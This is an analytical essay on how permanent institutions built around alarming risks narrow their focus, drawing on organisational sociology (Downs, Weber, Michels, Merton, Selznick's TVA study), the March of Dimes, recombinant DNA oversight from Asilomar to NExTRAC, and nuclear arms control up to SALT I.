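# How the institutions that keep a risk issue alive also narrow it: nuclear weapons, climate, gene splicing and AI

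## How organisations change the causes that create them

Governments often respond to public alarm by founding an organisation, which usually outlives the alarm. A standing body is a permanent organisation, committee or treaty regime that is responsible for a risk and keeps working when public attention falls. Examples include the committee that began overseeing American gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, the secretariat of the United Nations climate convention, and the institutes that Britain and the United States set up from 2023 to test artificial intelligence (AI) models.

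Many of these bodies began under a catastrophic framing, which presented the issue as a threat of mass death, the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Their daily work tends to be smaller and easier to measure, such as counting missile launchers, adding up tonnes of carbon dioxide or scoring a model's answers on a test. One explanation is that a body survives by dropping the catastrophic framing, since few treasuries will fund an emergency for thirty years. Another is that nobody can administer a catastrophe, so people reduce the danger by splitting it into tasks that officials can carry out and check. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Sociologists have studied such changes of purpose since the early twentieth century, mostly in political parties, government agencies and charities, and they developed most of the vocabulary for describing them.

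### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public rarely keeps its attention on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem remains unsolved. Attention rises and falls in five stages:

1. The pre-problem stage. The bad condition already exists, often in its worst form, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it.
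2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event, such as the American city riots of 1965 to 1967, wakes the public, and politicians promise a cure within a short time.
3. Realising the cost of significant progress. The cost includes more than money, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of people, as smog comes from their cars.
4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the thought away, and others are simply bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm.
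5. The post-problem stage. The issue passes into what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

The last stage differs from the first because institutions and programmes created at the peak "almost always persist", Downs wrote, and often have some effect after the public has moved on. An issue that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has never discovered. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the War on Poverty of the 1960s. In 1972 it still existed and some of its programmes were doing well, on far less money than a decisive reduction of poverty would have required.

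President Nixon tried to dismantle that office in 1973 and failed, but President Reagan succeeded in 1981 (LaRochelle, 2023, *A Mission Without Precedent*). The law that ended the office's successor agency on 1 October 1981 also created a small Office of Community Services inside the Department of Health and Human Services to succeed it, according to the statutory note in CustomsMobile's *Community Services Administration*.

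Downs had relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, used the official manual of the United States government to code 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which a federal organisation began, ended or gave way to another. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, among them defence and welfare, organisational activity was on average 66 per cent greater after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs. But later activity often consisted of replacing existing organisations. In commerce, where the New Deal had created many agencies in the 1930s, 76 per cent of the changes in the 1940s were successions, in which a new organisation took over an old one's problem or clients. Peters and Hogwood give several reasons for such turnover, but only one, that the problem has gone away, implies that the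 danger fell. The others are that the founders made mistakes in their haste, that a policy can develop only under a new organisation, and that political priorities have shifted.

The cycle fits some risks better than others. Downs was describing problems that already harm a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, and that are caused by arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority. A future nuclear war doesn't fit this description, because nobody has suffered from it yet. Peters and Hogwood also treat separately the surges of activity that follow wars and energy crises, which do not fade merely because the public has grown bored.

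Their count of organisational births and deaths has another limit, which they acknowledge. It does not capture changes in policy or purpose within an organisation that survives. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, greatly changed its approach to the environment with no significant change in its structure.

### Routinization, oligarchy and goal displacement

Max Weber, the German sociologist, described the earliest version of this process in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. People obey a prophet, a war hero or a revolutionary because they believe the leader has extraordinary gifts. Weber called this charismatic authority. In its pure form it has no salaries, fixed offices or rulebook, which makes it unstable. The followers want the community to last, and they also need to earn a living. The problem becomes acute when the leader dies and somebody has to choose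 a successor by some rule. Posts, incomes and procedures then grow around that rule. Weber called this change the routinization of charisma, and the term now covers any urgent or inspired cause turning into regular offices, budgets, procedures and careers. He did not regard it as a betrayal, because a movement that refuses to routinize generally dissolves.

Robert Michels, a younger colleague of Weber, judged organisations more harshly. His *Political Parties* (1911) drew heavily on the German Social Democratic Party, which was officially committed to revolution and equality. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot settle everything in meetings, so it hires officials. The officials learn skills that the members lack, and they come to control the newspapers, the funds and the agenda. Because their livelihoods depend on the party, they grow wary of anything that might provoke the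 state into banning it or seizing its funds. The party keeps revolution in its programme but stops planning for it. In Michels's account, ordinary prudence is enough to produce this change, even if no one is corrupt. He claimed that every large organisation goes the same way and called this the iron law of oligarchy, but his evidence did not support so general a claim. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception, an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and regularly voted each other out.

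The American sociologist Robert Merton added a mechanism he called the displacement of goals, in which a means, such as a rule or a measure, becomes the end that an organisation pursues. It does not depend on anyone's interest in survival. In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, Merton reasoned that an office works only if its staff apply the rules reliably, so it trains them to care about the rules. They come to treat the rules as absolute, and then fail to adapt to cases the rule-makers did not foresee. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived continuously in the United States for five years, even though he had been away on an American expedition to Antarctica.

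Michels and Merton describe different tendencies, which can occur in the same organisation. Michels expected officials to drop the aims that endanger the organisation and keep the safe ones. Merton expected them to cling to a familiar procedure even where they would lose nothing by giving it up.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) became the standard study of how an organisation changes its purposes by taking in outsiders. Selznick took his doctorate under Merton at Columbia University and also drew on Weber and Michels (Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

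Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as a public corporation outside any government department. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* recounts that incomes in the valley were about half the national average, and that the new agency had to control floods, supply electricity, fight malaria and stop soil erosion. Private power companies resented a public competitor, and Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, tried to bring the TVA's work into his own department. David Lilienthal, one of the three founding directors and later the chairman, defended the agency's independence with a doctrine of grass-roots democracy, under which it would work through the valley's own people and institutions.

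In farming, the institutions were the land-grant colleges, state universities that taught agriculture and sent county agents out to advise farmers. The colleges were allied with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which spoke for the more prosperous farmers and had friends in Congress. Harcourt Morgan, another of the founding directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant college. Under him, the TVA let the colleges run the programme that tested the fertiliser it made on demonstration farms. Selznick called such an arrangement co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs new people into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz).

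The TVA gained a constituency that would defend it, above all in its fight over electric power. The price, on Selznick's account, came out of its other aims:

- The agency had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs and keep them in public hands for conservation and recreation. The agricultural staff opposed this, and the TVA cut its purchases back.
- It sided with the colleges against two other New Deal agencies, the Soil Conservation Service and the Farm Security Administration. The latter existed to help poor farmers and tenants.
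- The help it gave to farmers went mostly to those who were already better off, and the Black agricultural colleges had almost no share in the programme.

Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation by whether the organisation actually gives up power. In formal co-optation, it gives outsiders public positions because it needs legitimacy or a channel to the people it administers. The outsiders share the responsibility but get little control. The TVA's local farmers' associations, which mainly bought and handled fertiliser, were co-opted in this way. In informal co-optation, the organisation lets a group that could do it real damage shape its decisions. It keeps this quiet because an open admission would undermine its claim to serve everyone. The land-grant colleges had this kind of influence over the TVA. A dictionary entry, *co-optation*, adds that organisations also bring people in for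 their specialist knowledge, which is the usual reason in a technical field.

The meaning of "co-optation" has since shifted. Some later writers stress the damage to the people whom an organisation takes in. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), for instance, treats co-optation as a way for leaders to keep power by inviting others to share it. In Selznick's main example, the damage was to the agency, whose own programme changed to suit its new partners. The most useful definition covers both cases. Co-optation means taking critics or their demands into an organisation in a way that protects the organisation from them but compromises its aims or theirs.

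Betz reports that critics often accuse Selznick of reifying the organisation, writing as if it were a creature with its own needs and defences. Colignon, in *Power Plays*, re-examined the agency's early history and attributed its development to open political conflict, in which a network of New Deal policy-makers used the Depression and the promise of electricity to outmanoeuvre opponents. The difference matters for any claim about institutional survival, because in Selznick's account an organisation drifts as it adapts to its surroundings, whereas Colignon describes particular people winning and others losing, with a different result possible.

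Asterisk also questions how much the TVA gave away. The agency shared its farm work, parks and libraries with local partners, but it built the dams with its own staff, whom it chose by rigorous testing and managed through an unusually good accounting system. Its engineers finished the enormous Douglas Dam in little more than a year during the war. On this reading, the grass-roots doctrine was largely political cover for a disciplined bureaucracy. Selznick's findings still hold in a narrower form, since the agency surrendered some aims at the edge of its work but protected the core. Asterisk argues that the doctrine later did harm because the staff came to believe it, and that by the 1970s their habit of improvising had produced overruns and serious safety violations at every nuclear reactor the TVA built.

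The original mandate was so broad that it is also hard to say what counts as a surrender. An agency told to improve a whole river basin has to choose between aims, and its choice will look like a betrayal to anyone who wanted something else. Selznick's stronger evidence is therefore that the agency's choices kept favouring the partners who could hurt it. Later work supports this beyond the TVA. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* used five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found support for the idea that outside partners can tilt an organisation's work towards its more advantaged clients. This is evidence about who benefits, and it doesn't settle whether founding aims disappear.

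### The March of Dimes

Organisations can also survive by expanding their missions. In January 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had paralysed, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to "lead, direct, and unify the fight" against the disease, according to *Marching to a Different Mission* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. The foundation later took the name of its fund-raising campaign, the March of Dimes. When Jonas Salk's vaccine proved effective in 1955, the foundation had largely achieved its aim and had to decide whether to close.

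David Sills was studying the foundation's volunteers at about that time. In *The Volunteers* (1957) he distinguished goal displacement from the succession of goals, in which an organisation that has reached its aim, or can no longer pursue it, adopts a new one. The foundation had not yet made its choice when the book came out. EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins* dates its move to new goals to 1958, when it turned to birth defects, premature birth and infant mortality. Now called March of Dimes, it gives its purpose as the health of all mothers and babies.

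According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the foundation at first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered only after it concentrated on birth defects. So even the standard example of an organisation surviving by widening its cause includes a stage of narrowing. Donors were more willing to follow the foundation from one specific problem to another than to health in general.

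A charity can change its cause more freely than most standing bodies. Its trustees can choose a new disease, while a treaty secretariat needs its member governments' agreement to take up a new danger, and a government institute works within the remit ministers give it. The foundation also had a clear success to build on. Still, the case shows that an organisation can last without narrowing. Estimating how often organisations do narrow requires larger samples, such as William Gamson's sample of American protest groups.

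### What can narrow, and what to ask

"Narrowing" can mean three different changes, which arguments about permanent organisations often fail to distinguish. A government might, for example, set up a dam inspectorate after a burst dam floods a city.

| What narrows | What happens at the inspectorate |
|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Inspectors stop preparing for another burst and deal with leaks that would flood a few fields. |
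| Range of harms | They still prepare for a burst, but consider only drowning and leave out ruined crops and the loss of drinking water. |
| Range of remedies | They will strengthen any dam, but no longer discuss taking one down. |

Any of these kinds of narrowing can occur without the others. The TVA lost remedies, such as public ownership of the land around its reservoirs, while the March of Dimes widened the range of harms it addressed. Neither began with the prospect of civilisation collapsing, so neither case shows what happens to severity. Narrowing in severity is what critics mean when they charge that an organisation survives by giving up its catastrophic framing.

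We can apply these ideas to a permanent organisation by asking four questions: what danger it was set up to address, what it came to count or test, which parts of the issue people dropped, and whether the danger fell or the wider framing returned.

Evidence of the founding danger has to come from documents of the time, because organisations rewrite their own origins, as Lilienthal did. An organisation's working measure is the quantity it counts or tests as a stand-in for the danger. Merton's argument applies here, since a measure that begins as a means of watching the danger can become the thing that staff work to improve. When people drop part of the original concern, it matters whether they gave up a claim about severity, a kind of harm or a remedy, and who wanted it dropped. Giving up an aim in a bargain with a powerful partner also differs from giving it up because new evidence showed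 the fear was mistaken.

The question about the danger itself is the hardest to answer and the easiest to leave out. An organisation's task may shrink because officials have lost sight of the threat or because they have dealt with most of it, as the polio foundation had by the late 1950s. The wider framing may also return. Downs expected any problem that had once held national attention to regain it occasionally, or to become linked to whichever problem had replaced it.

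## Recombinant DNA: from open questions to laboratory containment

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to use enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. A carrier called a vector, often a small ring of DNA known as a plasmid, takes the recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut, and this worried some of the researchers. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, but gave up that step in 1971 after colleagues objected.

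In a 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Such bacteria might spread among people and cause more cancer. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk with few experimental data. Laboratories everywhere still observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

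The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards, find ways to stop the molecules spreading and write guidelines for laboratories. They had thus defined the issue as one of laboratory safety before any agency was in charge of it. Others framed it as a potential catastrophe. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned in 1976 that nobody could call back a new form of life once it had escaped, and *Time* magazine ran an article called "Doomsday", subtitled "Tinkering with Life".

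### Matching experiments to containment

In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the moratorium should end. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched in strength to the estimated risk of each experiment. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, heckled that they couldn't even measure the risks. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now thought there was no danger. The organisers admitted that the first risk estimates would be partly intuitive and expected to revise them.

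The statement set out four levels of containment. Physical barriers included safety cabinets, filtered air and showers. The biological barriers, which the organisers expected to contribute most, were bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory and vectors that could not move into other hosts.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
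| Low risk | Copying purified DNA with a known, harmless function | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate risk | Copying random fragments of DNA from a warm-blooded animal | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria and vectors |
| High risk | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and vectors |

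The DNA of warm-blooded animals seemed more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, and the organisers singled out primates. Copying random fragments of monkey DNA in *E. coli* therefore required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria. Once biologists had identified a fragment and shown it to be harmless, they could use ordinary vectors, and could move to a low-risk laboratory when safer vectors became available. Frog DNA could start in a low-risk laboratory with the safest bacteria available. The participants thought some experiments too dangerous to do at all, including copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

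The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, set up in October 1974, turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines, which the agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The physical containment levels became P1 to P4, and the biological levels EK1 to EK3. Experiments with monkey DNA now needed either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. To qualify as EK2, a strain had to be so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million would keep the copied DNA alive under natural conditions. This survival rate and the laboratory grades became the committee's working measures. But the rules bound only NIH-supported research, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out, so a company spending its own money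 could ignore them.

### What the organisers set aside

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that the meeting would not deal with biological weapons or with altering human genes. Weapons seemed settled because governments had agreed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Altering human beings raised moral questions that Baltimore did not think the participants could resolve in a few days. Lewis (2009) later defended the narrow agenda, arguing that containment was the only question science could in principle answer and the only one scientists had to settle before research could resume.

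The organisers gave less attention to who should decide. They had invited mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and journalists. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter arguing that researchers should not make such decisions for everyone else. Cobb writes that participants accepted limits on their work largely because they feared harsher ones from the federal government. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks the whole effort at self-regulation would have looked self-serving if news of the patent application had come out.

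At Asilomar, the range of harms under discussion narrowed to accidents, and the range of remedies to better containment. The range of severity narrowed little, since the participants kept a category of forbidden experiments.

The question of who should decide came up again within months. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting on whether to ban all gene splicing, which would have stopped work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015)). The city paused the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to study them. In early 1977 the panel let the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Ordinary citizens were evidently able to handle the subject, and they reached much the same answer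 as the scientists.

### Why the rules relaxed

The NIH loosened the guidelines several times between 1978 and 1982, until most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* needed little more than good hygiene. Two pieces of evidence helped. Infectious-disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that gene splicing was very unlikely to turn this strain into an epidemic germ. In 1979 an NIH team reported that mice exposed to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus rarely became infected.

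Susan Wright, a historian of science, went through the records of these meetings for a 1986 article and for *Molecular Politics* (1994). She found that the specialists had answered a narrower question than the one raised in the 1974 letter. They agreed about epidemics, but some still thought that a bacterium making a hormone or toxin could harm the person carrying it or pass its genes to hardier strains. The public heard mainly about the agreement on epidemics, which was reassuring. Wright also noted that companies and universities had begun to expect large profits from the technique at about the same time.

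In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Sheldon Krimsky argued that scientists had presented a choice about values as a technical one. Biologists, in his view, have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should bear for the sake of research. Krimsky had served on the Cambridge panel and then, from 1978 to 1981, on the NIH committee, after the health secretary brought in more outsiders. Selznick might have called the appointment of outsiders co-optation, but Krimsky remained a critic after serving on the committee.

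In *Taking responsibility* (2025), J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that scientists who govern themselves may win public acquiescence and keep their autonomy for a while, but that people eventually respond with distrust. In an earlier essay, *CRISPR Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology, Hurlbut and two co-authors complained that later scientists were copying a mythical version of the Asilomar meeting, which they called "Asilomar-in-memory".

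Berg replied to such criticism in a 2008 *Nature* essay, writing that researchers had by then done countless recombinant DNA experiments and that, as far as anyone knew, none had harmed public health. California Curated's *Genetic Guardians* quotes him as saying that the most important lesson of Asilomar was that scientists "were capable of self-governance".

Berg has the stronger argument about the danger that prompted the moratorium. If an epidemic of engineered *E. coli* had been likely, decades of routine gene splicing would probably have revealed one. Wright's criticism of the process is still valid, because officials relaxed most of the rules before much of this experience existed. We also can't draw conclusions from the record about weapons or altered embryos, because the committee's measures did not cover them. But the NIH did relax its measures as the evidence came in, so there was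 little of the goal displacement that Merton would have predicted.

### Evans on ethics commissions

The sociologist John Evans studied a similar narrowing in the debate about changing human genes. In *Playing God?* (2002), he distinguishes thick debate from thin. In a thick debate, people argue about ends and means together, including questions such as whether parents should choose their children's traits at all. In a thin debate, they take the ends as given and ask which means serve them best, with questions such as whether a treatment is safe and the patient has consented.

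Evans gathered publications on human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to 1995 and analysed who cited whom, to see whose arguments had shaped the debate in each period. The Louisville Institute's *Playing God?*, Evans's own summary of the project, describes a second part, in which Evans studied documents and interviews from a government commission and a United Methodist Church commission.

Evans found that in the 1960s theologians challenged scientists who spoke openly of improving the human species, and legislators began to consider restrictions. The scientists retreated to the modest aim of curing disease. They also steered the debate towards government advisory commissions. A reviewer in The Christian Century explains that these commissions lacked the regulatory powers scientists feared. Bioethicists joined them and judged proposals by four fixed ends: autonomy, justice, doing good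 and avoiding harm. Religious arguments lost influence, as did secular arguments that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

In 1980, leaders of the main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations in the United States wrote to President Carter to ask who would decide what counted as human good once people could engineer life. A presidential commission responded with *Splicing Life* in 1982. The commission treated the phrase "playing God" mainly as a warning about unforeseen consequences. It found gene therapy that affected only the patient much like other medicine, but was more cautious about changes that children would inherit.

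Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, objects that Evans sorted authors in a way that favoured his thesis, because anyone who argued thickly did not count as a bioethicist. This excluded Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's bioethics council. Wolpe also suggests that a public commission in a liberal democracy should perhaps leave ultimate ends to newspapers, pulpits and private conversation. Ritola, in *Playing God?*, adds that Evans tends to equate thick debate with the view that acts are right or wrong in themselves, although people who judge acts by their results can also argue about ultimate ends. These criticisms weaken Evans's claim about bioethicists as a profession more than his finding that official commissions preferred thin arguments, which Wolpe's defence of the commissions partly concedes.

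### The committee after the danger receded

As laboratory accidents came to seem less alarming, the NIH committee began in the mid-1980s to review proposals for gene therapy in patients. The Asilomar organisers, who had helped to create the committee, had set this subject aside. The committee took up only part of it, as its members announced that they would not consider changes to the genes that people pass on.

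The committee's role in this second task shrank too. In *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), the NIH proposed abolishing the committee, but after public comment kept it and removed its power to approve individual trials. By 2018 the heads of the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, were arguing that their agencies duplicated each other's work (Mezher, *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies*, 2018). According to the NIH, the committee had historically reviewed about 20 per cent of gene-therapy trials in public, but only 1 per cent qualified after the criteria changed in 2016. In April 2019 the NIH ended these reviews and left oversight of the trials to the FDA and local safety boards. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and widened its brief to emerging biotechnologies in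 general.

Despite its wider brief, the committee was told in a May 2025 email from Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, that it was ending, and it held its last meeting that September, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Public Citizen dates the termination to June and found cost-cutting listed as the reason in a federal database. The committee's formal status is less clear, because its NIH web page, *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, still carries a charter dated 24 September 2025. The charter puts the annual cost at about $420,000, including staff.

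### The excluded questions return

The question of weapons remained open. The Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved. In the United States, deliberate misuse of biology became the responsibility of a new body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which first met in 2005. Its hardest case came in 2011, when two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus might leak, but the purpose of the experiments was also dangerous, because publishing a method for making the virus spread this way might help an attacker. The government stopped funding some research of this kind in 2014, resumed in 2017 under a new review process, and ordered another pause in May 2025.

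A catastrophic framing returned with mirror life. Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and nearly all organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite ones. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) explains that viruses probably could not infect it. Human immune defences might also largely fail to recognise it. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants on an unprecedented scale. They recommended that nobody make such bacteria unless strong evidence of safety emerges. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells, so, as in 1974, some of those raising the alarm were giving up their own experiments. This time they proposed not making the organism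 at all, because they doubted that any containment would be reliable enough.

In February 2025 some 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, and this time the organisers put biological weapons, mirror life and public involvement on the programme. The meeting produced 27 "entreaties", including one condemning biological weapons, and each needed the support of only a tenth of the participants, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The 1975 participants had a single question to settle and a funding agency ready to enforce the answer through its grants, but those in 2025 had neither. They also hardly discussed the kind of research done on bird flu, although the organisers had raised it, and did not debate altering human embryos. Campaigners quoted by GMWatch rejected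 the event as a closed-door meeting of screened participants that several critical scientists had tried and failed to get into.

Some participants applied the old method to new dangers. One group discussed environmental safety levels, modelled on the laboratory grades, for organisms deliberately released into soil or water. Another proposed graded access to the data behind AI models that design biological molecules. Such information is hard to contain. According to Rice University, the developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, had left out viruses that infect humans, but within a month of publication a user had put the viral data back and posted the altered model online.

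## Nuclear weapons: from abolition to counted limits

The scientists at Asilomar wanted to make gene splicing safe enough to continue, but governments began nuclear diplomacy with the larger aim of abolishing nuclear weapons. In January 1946, less than six months after American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to draw up plans for eliminating atomic weapons.

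David Lilienthal, the TVA's chairman, led the panel of advisers that drafted the American plan. The panel doubted that inspectors alone could police a ban, since a country with nuclear power stations would already have done much of the work on a bomb. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Uranium mining by any government would then be evidence of a violation. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan in June, told the commission it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, representing the Soviet Union, proposed that states destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The commission approved Baruch's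 version in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

The aim became even broader before diplomats set it aside. On 20 September 1961 John McCloy, an adviser to President Kennedy, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, issued a joint statement of principles for "general and complete disarmament". Every country would disband its armed forces, except those needed to keep order at home and supply a United Nations peace force. It would also eliminate its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in timed stages and under international inspection. McCloy and Zorin could not agree whether inspectors should check the weapons a country still kept or only those it was giving up, and later negotiators never resolved this.

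Abolition remained a legal goal under Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires the parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. But the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in the same month as the McCloy-Zorin statement, worked for most of its existence on partial limits to weapons that both sides intended to keep.

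### The case for a stable balance

The reasoning behind partial limits was already in print. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences had published a special issue of its journal in the autumn of 1960, Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960). Its contributors had not stopped fearing catastrophe. In the foreword Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who sat on the president's science committee, warned of an increasingly likely war that would eradicate civilisation and perhaps humanity. But nearly all of them had worked closely with the American government, and the journal's editor, Gerald Holton, explained that much of the emphasis came from a simple necessity. Any treaty would have to satisfy the country's own policy advisers and the Senate. (The issue did include Erich Fromm, the psychoanalyst, arguing for unilateral disarmament.)

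Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, broke more openly with the disarmament tradition in an essay for the issue, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted 2005). He took deterrence for granted and asked how two enemies could make it safer. He argued that both would gain from reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. They would also gain from preventing false alarms and stopping third countries from dragging them into a war. The two sides could do all this without trusting each other, and Schelling compared them to ancient despots who exchanged hostages while continuing to hate each other.

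An example with invented figures shows why the type of weapon might matter more than the number. Two countries each have 1,000 missiles in fixed underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, striking first would be foolish, because a country that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while its victim can reply with 500 missiles. If both countries keep the same number of missiles but put ten warheads on each, an attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 200 missiles, and keeps 800 in reserve. Each government knows that the other can work this out, so in a crisis both have a reason to fire before they lose their missiles.

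Smaller forces can even be more vulnerable. If the two countries cut down to ten single-warhead missiles each, one that had secretly kept another 20 could disarm the other, whereas 20 hidden missiles would make little difference if each side had 1,000. A missile submarine that nobody can find removes much of the temptation to strike first, because its crew can wait out an attack and still retaliate. A government might therefore sensibly welcome more submarines on both sides. Schelling called it an open question whether enemies should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones, and noted that arms control might cost more than the arms race it replaced.

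Schelling and his Harvard colleague Morton Halperin set out three objectives for arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The analyst Michael Krepon summarises them in Arms Control Wonk's *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (2018) as avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of any war that breaks out. The first and third can conflict. A missile defence would save lives in a war, but a government that believed its cities were safe might be more willing to start one.

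The range of remedies narrowed, though the harm they were meant to prevent was as severe as before. The arms controllers were still trying to prevent the end of civilisation, but they no longer expected to do it by abolishing the bomb. They thought that abolition was probably unattainable and that the last steps towards it might be dangerous.

Schelling foresaw practical problems. Analysts would have to study each weapon before anyone could say whether limiting it was wise, experts would disagree, and new technology might change the answer within a year. A reconnaissance satellite that gives warning of an attack, for example, can also find targets for one. If negotiators split a broad agreement into pieces small enough to analyse, each piece might favour one side so clearly that the other would refuse to sign. Counting weapons avoids most of these difficulties.

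### What SALT counted

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. "Strategic" weapons are those with the range to reach the other superpower's homeland. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, usually called SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes in submarines.

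| Item | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| Heavy bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads | No limit | No limit |

Each country had to retire older launchers to reach its submarine ceiling, so the totals could not rise above 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

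Launchers became the working measure because each side could count them by satellite, without the other's permission. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in dock, but in 1972 neither government would let foreign inspectors look under a missile's nose cone to count the warheads. Launcher counts were a poor measure from the start because they left out how many warheads each missile carried. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which release several warheads at separate targets. Its new Poseidon submarine missile typically carried ten, but a submarine with 16 launch tubes still counted as 16 launchers.

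Both governments could have chosen differently. In 1970 American negotiators proposed a ban on MIRVs with inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviets were sure to refuse. The Soviets offered to ban production but allow testing, when only the Americans had finished their tests. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later admitted he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would be like.

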